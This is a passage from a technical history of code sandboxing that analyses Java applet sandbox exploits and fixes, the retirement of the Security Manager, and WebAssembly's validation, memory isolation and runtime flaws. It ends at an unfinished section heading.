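Oracle and Gowdiak disagreed about the cause of the flaws. In September 2013 an Oracle vice-president said that most of the problems dated from JDK 1.4 or earlier. Gowdiak replied that almost all the flaws his company had reported in 2012 and 2013 were in classes that Java 7 had introduced or changed. He had reported more than 20 reflection flaws to Sun in 2005, and since 2010 Sun's own coding guidelines had warned about methods that check only the immediate caller. New code had brought new flaws in the 1990s too, but this kind was already well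 known when Java 7 was released in 2011.

Fixes sometimes blocked the researchers' demonstration code without removing the underlying flaw. In 2013 Security Explorations reported a way to pass off one class as another, similar to the class-name confusion Saraswat described in 1997. Oracle released a fix, but in 2016 Gowdiak bypassed it by changing four characters in the original demonstration code. IBM twice failed to fix a flaw in its own software.

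Oracle also made it harder for applets to start. Update 11 raised the default security level so that Java would ask the user before running any unsigned applet, and later updates added more restrictions and warnings. Users again had to decide whether to trust the source of a program, which the sandbox was meant to make unnecessary.

### The flaws that exploits used

Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 exploits from public sources for *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), which examined how attacks had escaped the sandbox. Of the exploits, 64 targeted Oracle's Java, 22 IBM's and one Apple's. The flaws with a known identifier dated from 2003 to 2013.

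The researchers first tested whether each exploit worked. For those that aimed to escape the sandbox, they switched on the default Security Manager, ran the exploit and checked whether the Security Manager was still there afterwards. They discarded the exploits they could not get to work, cut the others down to their essential code and merged any that did the same thing in the same way. Of the 61 that remained, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three revealed information and two made the system unusable.

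Holzinger and colleagues then divided the exploits into building blocks, so that they could compare exploits that used different flaws for the same purpose. Three analysts checked the classification and settled disagreements in discussion. They identified nine weaknesses that at least a tenth of the exploits shared:

| Weakness | Exploits | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Using a restricted class | 32 | 52% |
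| Loading a class that should be out of reach | 31 | 51% |
| Defining a new class with full permissions | 31 | 51% |
| Reaching hidden methods or fields through reflection | 28 | 45% |
| Using a confused deputy | 22 | 36% |
| Using a method that depends on its immediate caller | 22 | 36% |
| Using method handles | 21 | 34% |
| Exploiting serialization or type confusion | 9 | 15% |
| Running privileged code so that every permission check succeeds | 7 | 11% |

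Restricted classes are parts of the library that only the library itself should use. One of them, `sun.misc.Unsafe`, can read and write memory directly. Applets are not supposed to load these classes, but many of the classes don't check permissions when a program uses them. In effect, Java had added capabilities to a library that was not designed for them. Restricted objects could leak to applets in many ways, and an applet that got hold of one could use it freely. In 22 exploits, the attacker used a restricted class to define a new class with every permission.

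Java 7 began with four restricted packages, not counting their subpackages. The number grew to eight by update 11 and had reached 47 in Java 8 update 92. Holzinger and colleagues call this growth "a dangerous trend" and would have preferred a proper permission check on each sensitive operation.

Ten of the confused deputies let an attacker call any static method, which is a method that belongs to a class rather than to a particular object. Nine of the ten shared a coding pattern in which a trusted class used reflection to call any method its caller chose, but always on the trusted object itself. Calling another class's method on that object would normally fail, but Java ignores the object when the method is static, so the call went through. Holzinger and colleagues blame the design of the reflection feature rather than the programmers who used it, because they think a method should not silently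 ignore what its caller passes to it.

More than 20 exploits depended on authority that library code received implicitly, just by being the immediate caller. Three others arranged for trusted code to do their work later, when the attacker's code was no longer on the stack. Only four, all for IBM's Java, relied on code that explicitly used its authority by calling `doPrivileged` and then ran whatever the attacker supplied. Holzinger and colleagues took this as a sign that explicit authority is easier to control, but they wanted more thorough studies before drawing a firm conclusion.

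These results point to the trusted library more than to the verifier. An applet that calls a library class to load another class can be well typed and pass the verifier. The mistake is in the library, which gives the applet something it should not have. Even in the serialization and type-confusion group, five of the nine exploits used serialization alone. Serialization turns an object into data from which a program can later rebuild it, and an attacker can prepare data that produces an object the library would never have created. Two of the other exploits in the group used type confusion alone and two used both, so type confusion appeared in only four of the 61 exploits.

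The tenth weakness in Security Explorations' first report to Oracle was a mistake in Java 7's verifier. It let a program create an object without running its superclass's constructor, much as applets had done in 1996.

The percentages are also an imperfect measure of the danger. They add up to far more than 100% because one exploit can count in several categories, such as confused deputies, restricted classes and reflection. Security Explorations supplied 52 of the original 87 exploits, and its researchers knew reflection well and had set out to find flaws in it, so their interests influenced the result. Those 52 were demonstrations for vendors, yet each counts as much in the percentages as an exploit that criminals used on a large scale. Flashback infected more than 650,000 Macs through type confusion, one of the rarer kinds of flaw in the sample.

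However, some evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion as the sample. The flaws behind US-CERT's January 2013 alert and its August 2012 alert, *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability*, were both confused deputies in the library.

### Would narrower rules have been enough?

The exploits depended on features that most programs hardly needed, so one possible response was to remove those features and keep the sandbox. *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (Coker, Maass and colleagues, 2015) examined how harmless open-source programs used the Security Manager. Developers often misunderstood it, and some used it for purposes that had little to do with security, such as preventing one component from shutting down the whole program. The harmless programs used only part of the sandbox's flexibility, and exploits interacted with the Security Manager in noticeably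 different ways.

Coker and colleagues turned these differences into two rules that the JVM could enforce while a program was running. Both apply once the program has installed a Security Manager strict enough to protect itself:

- No code may replace the Security Manager or switch it off.
- Code with limited permissions may not bring in new code that has more.

They tested the rules on ten Java 7 exploits from Metasploit, a widely used public collection. The second rule alone stopped four, and the two rules together stopped all ten. The harmless programs in their tests kept working.

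Six of the ten exploits therefore failed only because they tried to change the Security Manager. Attackers usually switched it off because that was convenient and nothing prevented it. But code with full permissions can pass the Security Manager's checks, so it could read the user's files without switching it off. The first rule might have become less effective once attackers knew about it. The second rule is closer to the cause, since half of the exploits in Holzinger's sample defined a class with full permissions.

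Holzinger and colleagues proposed changing the library itself. They estimated that replacing a few methods whose behavior depends on their immediate caller would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits. `Class.forName`, for instance, already had an alternative that made the programmer state which class loader to use.

The 2017 study tested part of this idea on OpenJDK 8, the open-source edition of Java. The researchers used a simple program to find 86 methods that inspected the call stack, then read them all and found shortcuts in 35. They removed the shortcut from 32, so that these methods always made a full permission check, and deleted one method that nothing in the library used. They had to leave the last two unchanged because the permission check itself called them, so making them run the check would have caused endless recursion.

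The library's own code relied on the shortcuts, so many of its calls would have failed without them. A second program found 1,399 such calls and wrapped almost all of them in `doPrivileged`. This kept old applications working and let reviewers see each use of authority.

The shortcuts saved very little time, although speed had been one reason for having them. Twelve benchmark programs ran at most about 1% slower with the changed library. When the researchers timed the altered methods alone, with a Security Manager running, the median rose from 0.45 to 2.05 microseconds per call. The full checks also had less of the stack to examine than one might expect, because `doPrivileged` ends the search early.

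The gain in security was harder to establish. Holzinger and colleagues reviewed 48 exploits from Security Explorations and found at least four that depended on shortcuts. The new checks would block all of these, but they are far fewer than the earlier figure of 36% for confused deputies might suggest, because a confused deputy need not involve a shortcut. `Class.forName`, for example, gives a library class more than it would give an applet, but it is not a shortcut because it does not skip a permission check. The conversion also preserved any confused deputy already in the library, because the program put both good and bad calls inside `doPrivileged`. Someone would still have had to review those calls one at a time.

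Java's permissions were another obstacle. A program that had relied on a shortcut to inspect its own classes would now need a permission, but the only suitable one let it inspect everyone else's as well. Holzinger and colleagues wanted reflection permissions as precise as those for files, and acknowledged that designing them would be complex. They reported their results to Oracle, which was considering the changes for a later version.

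This research continued after applets had lost their importance. In *A Systematic Hardening of Java's Information Hiding*, Holzinger and Bodden (2021) strengthened the protection of the library's private methods and fields. Their version blocked 84% of the attacks in a large sample that relied on reaching such members, with an average slowdown below 2%. The same year, as Oracle prepared to retire the Security Manager, Foojay's *JEP 411* (2021) defended the permission system as a layer that could still limit the damage when others failed. The article argued that existing tools addressed every criticism of the system except the cost of development.

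Together, these studies make a good case that Oracle could have stopped many known exploits without slowing Java much. They are weaker evidence that the sandbox would then have withstood determined attackers. The researchers tested their repairs mostly on old exploits, whose creators had not tried to get around them. Also, 28 of the 61 exploits in the 2016 study needed only one flaw. Those flaws were scattered through different parts of Java, so Holzinger and colleagues saw no systematic way to prevent them.

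The work would also have had to continue with every release. Anyone who added a method to the library could create a new confused deputy, and avoiding that took a detailed understanding of the whole security model. Gowdiak points out that Carnegie Mellon's CERT had drawn up 168 secure coding rules for Java and 116 for C, even though Java was supposed to be the safe alternative to C.

Google had strong reasons to make the sandbox work, because its App Engine service ran customers' Java programs on Google's machines. Google limited which library classes the programs could use and added its own defences against known attacks. Security Explorations still reported 41 issues in the service. Late patching was part of the reason. App Engine was missing about 100 of Oracle's security fixes, and a published exploit would have worked against it for well over a year. But Google's engineers also told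 Security Explorations that it was "really *really* hard" to support features such as reflection securely. They decided to treat the JVM as already compromised and concentrate on building another sandbox around it.

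## 2015 to 2026: Java stops confining code inside the virtual machine

In 2021, after the main browsers had stopped running applets, Java's maintainers adopted much the same view as Google's engineers.

Java's browser plugin depended on NPAPI, an interface from the 1990s that let browsers load outside software. Chrome dropped NPAPI in 2015, and Firefox kept it only for Flash after 2017. Java's maintainers then withdrew their own support for applets in stages, mostly through JDK Enhancement Proposals (JEPs), the documents in which OpenJDK's developers propose and justify changes.

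| Year | Java version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | The maintainers deprecated the Applet API, the library classes for writing applets, which means they advised against using it |
| 2018 | 11 | Oracle removed the browser plugin and Java Web Start, which launched downloaded programs outside the browser |
| 2021 | 17 | JEP 411 marked the Security Manager for removal, and Java began to print a warning when someone switched it on |
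| 2022 | 18 | A running program could no longer install a Security Manager unless the user had allowed it at startup |
| 2025 | 24 | JEP 486 disabled the Security Manager permanently |
| 2026 | 26 | JEP 504 removed the Applet API |

Race (2024), in *JEP 504*, saw no reason to keep an API that nobody could use any more. Removing it took years of preparation, which began in 2016 and included rewriting thousands of Java's own tests, according to Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (2025).

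The Security Manager's classes are still in Java, though they no longer do anything useful. JDK 27, released on 15 September 2026, did not remove them, and none of the six proposals InfoQ (2026) listed for JDK 28, due in March 2027, would remove them. *JDK 27 Security Enhancements* (Mullan, 2026) highlights new encryption for network connections and a new way to store keys and certificates, but nothing that confines code.

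Every release before JDK 24 still includes a working Security Manager, and updates to JDK 8 still support applets in the few browsers that can run them.

### Switching it off safely

Thousands of lines of existing code called the Security Manager, so the maintainers had to decide what those calls should now do. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) describes their choices. If someone tries to start Java 24 with a Security Manager, the JVM reports an error and exits. Library code that checks for a Security Manager finds none and skips its permission check. `doPrivileged` just runs whatever the caller passes to it.

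Some programs skip that question and check directly whether an action is permitted. Java 24 always denies permission. Mullan and Buckley considered always granting it, which would have broken fewer programs, but a program might then have kept running unprotected without its maintainers noticing.

A few other features had relied on the Security Manager for safety. RMI, Java's system for calling methods on another computer, could download classes from that computer, but only with a Security Manager running. JDK 24 removed this ability, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*. Java could also run code embedded in certain XML documents. It had always disabled that feature when a Security Manager was present, so Mullan and Buckley planned to disable it by default in a later release.

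### No more applets, and a costly mechanism

The maintainers argued that applets had disappeared and that the Security Manager took too much effort for the protection it gave. Only the second argument helps much in judging whether a language virtual machine can confine hostile code, because even a perfect applet sandbox would have lost its purpose once nobody ran applets. The exploits of 2012 and 2013 probably hastened the end of applets, but Chrome and Firefox dropped NPAPI for nearly every plugin, so they were not judging Java's design in particular.

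The burden came from the growth of the library. Java 1.0 had eight `java.*` packages. JEP 411, the proposal that the Foojay article had opposed, says a library of that size could feasibly consult the Security Manager before every sensitive operation. By 2024, the library had over 1,000 methods that had to check for permission and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges, according to Mullan and Buckley.

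Even getting the current time could require extra privileges, because `LocalDateTime.now` has to read Java's time-zone file. A mistake in any of the 1,200 methods could create a confused deputy, although Holzinger and colleagues had found few exploits that used explicitly asserted privileges.

To support a feature that was off by default, OpenJDK's library developers reviewed every change to any of these methods and had to design each new API with permissions in mind. They also maintained about 4,000 tests, some of which checked that old exploits no longer worked. Mullan and Buckley expected to delete over 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

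According to JEP 411, application developers had to list every permission a program needed, because the Security Manager blocked everything else. A developer who wanted a program to read files from only one folder also had to grant permission for everything else the program did, such as writing files. The developer could not write a rule that allowed everything except reading other folders. If the program used a library, it also needed the library's permissions, unless the library used `doPrivileged` carefully.

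The easiest option was to grant every permission. Mullan and Buckley write that most of the few applications that enabled the Security Manager did this, which left it with nothing to enforce.

They base that claim on their own experience and cite no survey. Some of their other evidence of low use is weaker than they suggest. They note that hardly anyone discussed the warnings in JDK 17, but people who depended on the Security Manager could have avoided them by staying on an older version. Derby, Ant, SpotBugs and Tomcat all dropped support for it, but only after Java's maintainers had announced that it would be removed. Coker and colleagues' earlier study is more independent, and it too found that developers often misunderstood the Security Manager.

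JEP 411 also argues that the protection was weak. Most attacks on servers now use malicious data rather than malicious code, and the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on an industry list from 2020. It also could not stop attacks that exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed. Counting the 19 weaknesses against the Security Manager seems a little unfair, because a sandbox is meant to limit the damage after something has gone wrong and can be useful even if it doesn't prevent the original mistake. If malicious data causes a server to try to open a private file, a sandbox that denies access to the file still helps.

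### Shallow and deep sandboxes

Ron Pressler, an engineer on Oracle's Java team, accepted that sandboxes help in this way, but thought Java had the wrong kind. In *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager*, published on Inside Java a week after JEP 411, Pressler sorted sandboxes by where they check a request and what they consider when checking it.

Suppose a library has two methods, `saveSettings` and `exportReport`, and either can end up writing to the same configuration file.

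| Kind of sandbox | What it checks | What it can do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Which methods the confined code calls directly | Forbid calls to `exportReport` and allow calls to `saveSettings` |
| Simple deep | The operation itself, close to where it happens | Block the write or allow it, whichever method led to it |
| Path-dependent deep | The operation and the code that led to it | Allow the write through `saveSettings` but block it through `exportReport` |

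A shallow sandbox works well if the confined code needs only a few methods. If an application uses a large library, someone would have to judge what each method or other library element could lead to, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. A deep sandbox avoids this work because it only has to cover the operations that matter, such as writing a file, however the program reaches them.

Because the Security Manager inspected the call stack, its decisions depended on the code path that led to an operation. This let it express rules that a simple deep sandbox cannot, such as the one for an applet's font file. But the right permissions also depended on how the application and its libraries worked internally, so an update to any of them could make the policy wrong. Threads caused another problem. Modern programs often pass work from one thread to another, where it runs on a different stack,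 so developers had to capture the permissions and restore them in the receiving thread. Pressler notes that the Security Manager already worked only partially on Java's shared pool of threads, because full support would have made the pool too slow.

Pressler concluded that the Security Manager's flexibility made it ineffective because people either used it wrongly or avoided it. This fits the exploit record better than blaming the verifier would. A path-dependent sandbox has to give trusted code more authority than the code that calls it, and a confused deputy attack exploits that difference.

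Containers and hardware virtual machines are simple deep sandboxes. They apply the same limits to everything inside, so an attacker who misuses the Java library gains no extra access to the host. They also restrict machine code, whereas the Security Manager could not restrict such code once a program had loaded it. Mullan and Buckley recommend them for Java applications, along with operating-system controls such as seccomp and Apple's App Sandbox, and consider them easier to learn than the Security Manager.

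The drawback of this simplicity is that everything inside a container gets the same permissions. If a program needs a password that its plugins must not see, running both in one container does not protect the password. Oracle's *Secure Coding Guidelines for Java SE* (2025) therefore advises running untrusted code in a separate JVM from trusted code that holds sensitive information. This brings back the overhead of communicating between processes, which Sun had avoided by running applets and the library in the same process.

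Microsoft had already moved away from a similar system, code access security, in its .NET platform. Like Java, .NET runs bytecode in a language virtual machine, and code access security also granted permissions to pieces of code and inspected the call stack. Microsoft stopped applying the system's machine-wide policy by default in .NET Framework 4, released in 2010, and left the system out of .NET Core, the platform's successor. It now tells developers not to treat code access security as a boundary and to use containers, virtual machines or separate user accounts instead. JEP 411 cites .NET as evidence that permissions of this kind were falling out of favour.

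Two large platforms abandoned very similar designs, which makes it harder to blame the failure on Sun's early mistakes alone. But because the designs were so similar, the two cases aren't fully independent.

### Plugins without a Security Manager

Plugins were the hardest use to replace. A server's operator may want to load extensions that other people wrote and prevent them from opening files or shutting the server down, without the trouble of running each in its own process.

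On OpenJDK's mailing list, the developer Loïc Mathieu suggested a replacement that would let a program run a block of plugin code under stated limits, such as no new processes and no files outside a working folder. Buckley (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, described this as intercepting calls to the library and referred Mathieu to JEP 486. There, Mullan and Buckley say the maintainers designed and tested several interception mechanisms but found the possible uses too varied for any one of them to support. They also warn that truly malicious code could get around such interception in countless ways.

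In 2021 the maintainers planned to create replacements for a few common uses, including stopping a plugin from calling `System.exit`, which shuts down the whole JVM. In 2024 they instead offered example code that rewrites a program's bytecode as the JVM loads it, replacing each call to `System.exit` with an exception. In Java, a tool that rewrites other programs this way is called an agent, a term unrelated to AI agents.

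Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two related search engines that run third-party plugins, built replacements on this technique. JEP 411 had named Elasticsearch as one of the few applications that shipped with a policy limiting its own operations.

Elasticsearch's replacement, called entitlements, adds checks to sensitive methods in the Java library. Each plugin declares what it needs, such as network access, and the check examines the code that called the sensitive method rather than everything on the stack, so developers don't need `doPrivileged`. But a plugin that lacks an entitlement may be able to perform the restricted operation by calling other code that has it, much as applets exploited the immediate-caller checks in the Java library.

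OpenSearch 3.0, released in 2025, kept more of the old design. Its Java agent intercepts operations such as opening files and network connections, reads policy files in the old format, and checks the permissions of all the code on the stack. It covers far fewer operations than the Security Manager did.

Both designs suit plugins that might contain mistakes better than plugins that might be hostile. An administrator chooses which plugins to install, whereas a browser ran whatever applet a page contained. Pressler makes the same distinction and suggests a shallow sandbox for plugins, in which a custom class loader hides some library classes and replaces dangerous calls to others. Pressler adds that mixing trusted and untrusted code in the same process is still hard.

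GraalVM, a Java runtime from Oracle that can also run languages such as JavaScript, lets a Java program run guest code under one of four policies, from trusted to untrusted. The two strictest give the guest its own heap (the memory where a program keeps its objects), garbage collector and just-in-time compiler, though guest and host still share a process. So Oracle hasn't abandoned confinement within a process altogether. But these two policies are for guest languages rather than ordinary Java classes, and they keep the guest's objects in a separate heap, whereas Sun's applet sandbox relied only on types to separate an applet's objects from the host's.

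### What the verifier is still for

Java removed its permission system but kept the bytecode verifier. Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026) announced that JDK 27 would stop accepting `-Xverify:none` and `-noverify`, two options that turned verification off. The JVM is also still gaining rules. JDK 28 is due to include a preview of fields that a program must set before any code can read them, which prevents code from seeing the zeros and nulls in a partly built object.

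The just-in-time compilers still depend on verified bytecode, and type safety still protects trusted programs from many of the memory errors common in C. Java's modules, which group packages and can hide the library's internals from other code, also depend on type safety. So does a technique that Oracle's guidelines recommend, in which a program checks permission once and then gives the caller an object that represents that permission. The guidelines warn programmers not to let such objects leak. Wallach and colleagues had considered this capability style in 1997.

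It is less clear what happens when someone finds a flaw that only untrusted code could exploit. Oracle still publishes such flaws with a standard note that they affect people who run sandboxed applets or Java Web Start programs, not servers that run only trusted code. GraalVM's January 2026 advisory attaches the note to CVE-2026-21945, a flaw that could make a program hang or crash, and lists version 25 as affected. OpenJDK (2026) lists the same flaw for Java 8 to 25, with the same severity of 7.5 out of 10, but without the note.

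The note makes sense for Java 8, which still has applets and a Security Manager, but Java 25 has no sandbox. GCVE, a vulnerability database, has an Oracle entry that includes this note and lists 25.0.1 as the only affected version. Taken literally, the note limits the risk to people who use a feature that this version doesn't have. Oracle probably reused its old wording, but a reader can't tell from the entry whether anyone is at risk.

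OpenJDK doesn't assign CVE numbers to changes it regards as extra protection, and its instructions for reporting vulnerabilities don't mention flaws that only hostile code can exploit. Java's maintainers still repair these flaws, but they no longer promise a sandbox, and they advise against relying on a current JVM to confine untrusted bytecode.

Recent flaws support the maintainers' view that malicious data now matters more. GraalVM's April 2026 advisory lists nine flaws. An attacker could exploit seven of them through the library's own methods, for example by sending data to a web service. In November 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to find Java4Shell, a critical memory-corruption flaw in OpenJDK. Otto (2026) reports in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that a short string of letters could trigger it and give an attacker control of the server.

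The verifier could not prevent that, because the attacker didn't have to supply any bytecode. A Security Manager would have been little help, because it would have run in the same process the attacker had corrupted. A container or hardware virtual machine around the server could have limited what the attacker reached next.

Oracle released a fix for Java4Shell on 17 November, outside its traditional quarterly schedule. It had already said it would move Java towards monthly security updates because AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws, and told users to prepare for several such updates in 2027.

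## 2017 to 2026: WebAssembly, a smaller bytecode with a formal definition

In 2017, four years before Java's maintainers marked the Security Manager for removal, the makers of the four main browsers released WebAssembly, a bytecode for running untrusted programs. It lets a web page run software compiled from C and C++, such as games and video tools. *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues, 2018) reports that all the major browsers supported it by December 2018. Companies now run it on servers too.

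In *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly*, Haas, Rossberg and colleagues (2017) explain why browser makers wanted something new. Microsoft's ActiveX ran signed machine code and relied entirely on trust in the signer. Google's Native Client checked machine code before running it, but each program worked on only one kind of processor, and Chrome ran it in a separate process, where the program could not call JavaScript directly. Java and Flash were losing users because of problems with security and speed. In early WebAssembly tests, seven of the benchmark programs ran within 10% of the speed of ordinary machine code, and nearly all the programs tested took less than twice as long as machine code.

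Like Sun, WebAssembly's designers relied on software to confine untrusted code within the browser's own process. They ran it there because they wanted fast calls between WebAssembly and JavaScript. Haas and colleagues wrote that untrusted programs "can be safely executed in the same address space as other code". But the software's task was much simpler than in Sun's design.

| | Java | WebAssembly in 2017 |
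|---|---|---|
| Jumps | To any instruction in the method | Out of an enclosing block, or back to the start of an enclosing loop |
| Type of a local variable | Can change as the method runs | Fixed for the whole function |
| Description of the type check | More than 150 pages | One page |
| Formal definition | Researchers wrote one for parts of the language years later | Published with the design |
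| The program's data | Objects in the same heap as the host's | A separate block of memory |
| Files and network | Library classes with full access, which consult the Security Manager | Only the functions that the host supplies |

### Checking a loop in one pass

A WebAssembly program is called a module and consists mainly of functions. Like a Java method, a function has a stack for the calculation in progress and numbered variables, called locals. The factorial method from earlier could look like this, where `i32` means a 32-bit integer:

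```
func (param i32) (result i32) (local i32)
  i32.const 1
  local.set 1
  block
    loop
      local.get 0
      i32.const 0
      i32.le_s
      br_if 1
      local.get 1
      local.get 0
      i32.mul
      local.set 1
      local.get 0
      i32.const 1
      i32.sub
      local.set 0
      br 0
    end
  end
  local.get 1
end
```

Local 0 holds `n` and local 1 holds `result`. The number in a branch instruction counts outwards through the enclosing constructs, so `br 0` refers to the loop and `br_if 1` to the block around it. Branching to a loop restarts it, and branching to a block leaves it. A program therefore cannot jump into the middle of an instruction, or into a loop from outside.

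Every block and loop declares which types it takes from the stack and which it leaves there. Write C ⊢ e : s → t to mean that, in context C, the instructions e take values of types s and leave values of types t. The context lists the types of the locals and functions, and a label for each enclosing construct. Haas and colleagues' rules for the two constructs are:

- If C, label(t) ⊢ e : s → t, then C ⊢ block (s → t) e end : s → t.
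- If C, label(s) ⊢ e : s → t, then C ⊢ loop (s → t) e end : s → t.

A branch needs the label's types on top of the stack. The rules for block and loop differ only in what those types are. A branch to a block goes to its end, so the label has the result types t, while a branch to a loop goes to its start, so the label has the input types s. In the factorial function, the block and the loop both have the type "nothing → nothing".

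| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards | What the validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `i32.const 1` | i32 | |
| 2 | `local.set 1` | empty | The value has the type of local 1 |
| 3–4 | `block`, `loop` | empty | Adds a label for each; neither expects any values |
| 5–6 | `local.get 0`, `i32.const 0` | i32, i32 | |
| 7 | `i32.le_s` (is `n` zero or less?) | i32 | Two integers on the stack |
| 8 | `br_if 1` | empty | An integer to test; the block's label needs nothing more |
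| 9–10 | `local.get 1`, `local.get 0` | i32, i32 | |
| 11–12 | `i32.mul`, `local.set 1` | empty | Two integers, then one of the right type |
| 13–14 | `local.get 0`, `i32.const 1` | i32, i32 | |
| 15–16 | `i32.sub`, `local.set 0` | empty | As in steps 11 and 12 |
| 17 | `br 0` | – | The loop's label needs nothing |
| 18–19 | `end`, `end` | empty | The stack matches what the loop and block declared |
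| 20–21 | `local.get 1`, `end` | i32 | The stack matches the function's result |

The validator doesn't return to step 4 after the branch at step 17, because the types at the start of the loop are already known. Locals in WebAssembly never change type, and the loop's declaration gives the types on the stack. Java's original verifier, by contrast, sometimes had to check a loop again.

WebAssembly's validator catches a store of the wrong type sooner than Java's original verifier, which caught the null stored in `result` only on its second pass through the loop. If the WebAssembly version stored a floating-point number in local 1, the validator would reject that `local.set` immediately. An extra integer on the stack before `br 0` would be harmless, because a branch discards any values the label doesn't require, so the stack can't grow with each iteration.

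Java's stack maps also supply types where paths join, but Sun added them to a bytecode that already allowed a method to jump anywhere within itself. Haas and colleagues note that without the maps, Java's verification time could grow with the cube of a method's length. They measured WebAssembly validation at 75 to 150 MiB per second on one thread, roughly as fast as a one-gigabit network delivers code. Firefox's quickest WebAssembly compiler produced machine code in the same pass as validation.

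Compilers that produce WebAssembly have to do extra work to rearrange code that jumps around freely. Haas and colleagues found that such code was rare and that a simple algorithm could handle it.

### A definition that came with the language

Haas and colleagues defined execution as a set of rules that rewrite one state of the program into the next. A state has three parts: the store s, which includes the memory; the values v of the locals; and the instructions e that remain. They stated two theorems about states that have a type t:

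- **Preservation:** if (s; v; e) has type t and one step leads to (s′; v′; e′), then (s′; v′; e′) also has type t.
- **Progress:** if (s; v; e) has type t, then the program has finished with values, or has trapped, or can take another step.

A trap stops the program at once, for example when the program divides by zero. Together the theorems mean that a valid program runs forever, traps, or finishes with values of the right types. It never reaches a state for which the language has no rule. Klein and Nipkow's similar theorem for Java covered thirteen instructions, while these theorems covered all of WebAssembly except some details of how a module starts up.

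The 2017 proof was on paper. In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018), Conrad Watt presented a machine-checked proof of soundness, written in Isabelle, the proof assistant that Klein and Nipkow had used. Watt reported that writing the proof had exposed several problems in the official specification. Watt also built a verified interpreter and compared its behaviour with that of commercial runtimes, much as the Kimera team had done with its Java verifier.

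### A separate memory and no library

A module keeps its main data in a linear memory, a single array of bytes whose addresses start at zero. Each access combines an address k, which the program computes, with a constant offset o. To read or write b bytes, the program has to satisfy

k + o + b ≤ the size of the memory

or it traps. On 64-bit processors the runtime can often leave this check to the hardware. Since k and o are both 32-bit numbers, their sum fits in 33 bits and can't lead more than 8 GiB past the start of the memory. The runtime reserves 8 GiB of addresses and marks everything beyond the module's actual memory as inaccessible. A stray access then triggers the processor's memory protection, even though the module and the host share a process.

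This arrangement leaves much less for the type system to do. A Java program that turned a number into a reference could reach any object in the JVM. In the 2017 version of WebAssembly, a program can use any integer as a memory address without reaching outside its own memory. The runtime keeps the program's code, the call stack and the runtime's own data outside that memory.

A module also starts with no access to anything outside itself. It lists the functions it needs, and the host determines what to supply when it loads the module. A module that only compresses images does not need a function for opening files, and it cannot open any if the host does not supply one. This resembles the capability approach that Wallach and colleagues had considered for Java. WebAssembly's designers could adopt it more easily because they had no existing library to preserve.

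### What the design does not protect

A C program with a memory error still has it after compilation to WebAssembly. Haas and colleagues say that, at worst, such a program can "make a mess of the data in its own memory". That may be serious if the memory holds a password, or the name of a file the module is about to ask the host to delete. WebAssembly limits the damage somewhat by having the runtime check the type of any function called through a pointer. An attacker who corrupts the pointer can only redirect the call to another function of the expected type.

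Haas and colleagues acknowledge that the formal definition does not cover the host functions. Many server programs use WASI, a standard set of host functions for files, network connections and clocks. Wasmtime, an open-source runtime from the Bytecode Alliance, implements WASI. In May 2026 the project fixed a high-severity flaw, which Crichton (2026) announced in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*. The function for opening files could also empty them, and the flaw let a module do this even when the host had forbidden it to write.

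stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance* lists many more from October and November. One mistake in handling links between folders let a module with write access to a single folder reach every file that the host process could reach, on macOS and on older versions of Linux. Another let a module put a forbidden web address inside a request to a permitted one, where a proxy might act on it. These host functions were confused deputies, like many of the library methods in the Java exploits. The host has fewer of them to check than Java's maintainers had, and it can leave out any that a module doesn't need.

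WebAssembly is also becoming more complex. Haas and colleagues planned from the start to let modules use the browser's garbage collector, which meant adding references to objects. Wasmtime's newer features have brought type-checking errors like Java's. According to stack.watch, versions from 47 onwards accepted a program whose parts used different types for the same exception, so a module could corrupt the memory that held its objects. The known effect was a crash. A more serious flaw was in the code for asynchronous calls between modules. Wasmtime did not check the type of one function's result, so a module could overwrite about 16 KB of the host's stack, possibly enough to escape the sandbox.

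Even a correct runtime can leak secrets through the processor. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a comparison and runs ahead, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. When the comparison is a bounds check, the processor may read memory that the program isn't allowed to read. It discards the value, but the read changes which data are in the cache, the processor's small store of recently used memory. The program can detect that change by timing its own later reads, and so work out the secret. Researchers disclosed these attacks, called Spectre, in January 2018. A program can use them without breaking WebAssembly's rules, which don't cover timing.

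Browsers responded by making their clocks less precise, which slows the attack, and by moving websites into separate processes. Compilers can add instructions that replace an out-of-range address with a harmless one, even during speculative execution. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) lists Spectre mitigations among the project's standard defences. But *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), by a group of Google engineers that included Ben Titzer, one of WebAssembly's designers, concluded that untrusted code could read any memory in its address space. The group had already changed Chrome to rely on separate processes, which amounts to withdrawing the claim that untrusted code could safely share an address space with secrets.

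### The compiler as part of the sandbox

Most runtimes compile WebAssembly to machine code, and only that machine code enforces the sandbox. If the compiler omits a bounds check or computes an address wrongly, a valid module can access memory outside its own.

Many compiler mistakes don't have that effect. OSV's *GHSA-gw5p-q8mj-p7gh* describes one in Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, that made a bit-shift instruction return the wrong number. The error stayed inside the sandbox, but Wasmtime's developers still treated it as a security issue, as they do any departure from the specification.

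A mistake in computing an address is more dangerous. OSV's *CVE-2021-32629* describes a 2021 flaw in which Cranelift could treat a large positive address as a negative number, letting a module reach up to 2 GiB before the start of its memory. In 2023 the compiler allowed 35-bit addresses where WebAssembly permits 33 bits. These addresses can reach 32 GiB, so the 8 GiB of reserved addresses no longer caught every stray access. OSV's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023) rates this flaw 9.9 out of 10. It affected Wasmtime's default settings on x86-64, the processor family in most servers.

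### April 2026: twelve flaws in Wasmtime

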